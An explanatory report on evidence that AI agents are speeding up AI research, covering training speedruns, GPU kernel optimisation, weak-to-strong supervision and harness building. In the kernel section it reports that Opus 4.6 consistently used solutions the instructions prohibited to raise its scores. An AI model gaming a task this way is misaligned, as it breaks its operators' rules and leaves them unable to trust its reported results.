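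"Optimised" code that a model can still speed up 14-fold was far from optimal. In the speedrun, where dozens of contributors had already competed to improve the same program, Opus 4.8 improved it by 1.5%. A leading laboratory's training code is presumably closer to the speedrun program in how thoroughly it has been optimised, since a 1% saving on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars pays for a lot of engineering.

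### Kernels

Anthropic's kernel task comes with rough estimates of how long people need to reach a given speedup: about 1 hour for 4-fold, 8 hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold. By these estimates, each doubling of effort brings almost two doublings of speed between 1 and 8 hours, but only a quarter of a doubling between 8 and 40 hours. People's returns flatten here too, as expected when a program approaches the limits of the chip.

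In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. By mid-2026, newer models had closed this gap with the standard scaffold alone. Opus 4.7 reached 372-fold, Mythos 5 431-fold and Opus 5 449-fold. Opus 5's gain over Mythos 5 is only 4%, so this task too may have little room left for improvement.

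These are the best results from many attempts, so they took more effort than a single run. Anthropic normally runs 30 trials of each task. It found that Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions prohibited by the instructions in two parts of the kernel evaluation. A laboratory would have to check for this before using such a kernel, although checking that a kernel gives the right output is much easier than checking most research.

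A 449-fold speedup is due as much to the slow starting program as to the model, and no agent could come close to it on a serving kernel that engineers have already optimised well. But any gain on such a kernel would carry over to normal use on the same chip.

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the versions that score best. METR counts it among several AI contributions to problems that leading researchers had already worked on, but cautions that the size of these contributions is hard to judge against human effort and that developers mostly report successes. If one kernel improved after a thousand failed attempts on other kernels, reporting only the success would make the return to research effort look higher than it was.

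### Post-training and scaffolding

In Anthropic's largest published trial, agents based on Claude worked on the post-training problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

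At METR's wage of $150 an hour, two 40-hour weeks cost $12,000, so the budgets were similar and the agents achieved about four times as much. In the speedrun, by contrast, people would have been well ahead at $18,000. But this problem was newer, and a week is a short time for people to work on an open research question. The trial tested only one budget for each side, so it can't show how quickly returns diminish for either. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% may partly reflect solutions that suited the test setup. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

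To test scaffolding, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write a harness to help the much weaker Claude Haiku 3 with a text-based task. The best harness scored 0.975, above the 0.9 that Anthropic equates with about 8 hours of human work. The average attempt also exceeded 0.9, for the first time. The test leaves little room for higher scores, and Haiku 3 is so old that a harness that helps it might not help a current model.

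AI also appears to help people build the harness that AI agents use. Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 analysis of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors merged very high-effort work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures how much code people produced with AI's help, not how much Codex improved, and the contributors may have changed over the year.

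### Easy scoring and the order of automation

Many of these trials involve small training runs and kernels because such problems are well suited to testing agents. METR's criteria for a suitable problem include a single well-defined score, steady past progress and results that are cheap to check. METR acknowledges that choosing problems this way could overstate how useful agents are. The speedrun meets these conditions, and one training run takes under two minutes. Testing a pretraining method on a leading model may take millions of dollars of compute, so nobody is likely to let an agent try 700 variants. METR expects some work on post-training and inference to be cheap to check.

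The conditions that make a research task practical to use in a trial also make it practical to automate. An agent that gets a reliable score every five minutes can make progress by trial and error, without much judgement about which experiment to run next. Agents will therefore probably take over work on kernels, serving software and the tuning of small training runs first. Scaffolding and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could follow soon. Designing architectures and data mixtures for the largest runs would come later. Pretraining research may therefore split, with agents doing the small experiments and people deciding which results are worth testing at scale.

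Evidence from inside Anthropic fits this order. The Opus 5 system card describes AI's contribution as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest a better next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

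The work that agents take over first may not produce the largest gains, since kernels can only be made so fast and the agents in the speedrun soon ran out of improvements they could find. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it still saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, though it saw early signs of a possible acceleration. It did not run the automated research tasks it had used on earlier models, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

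METR's method could replace such tasks if someone applied it to inference. People and agents would start from serving software that many engineers have already optimised, and would get the same budgets to reduce the cost of running one model on one type of chip. Scoring would be about as quick as in the speedrun. Because the software is already in use, any gain would directly increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.
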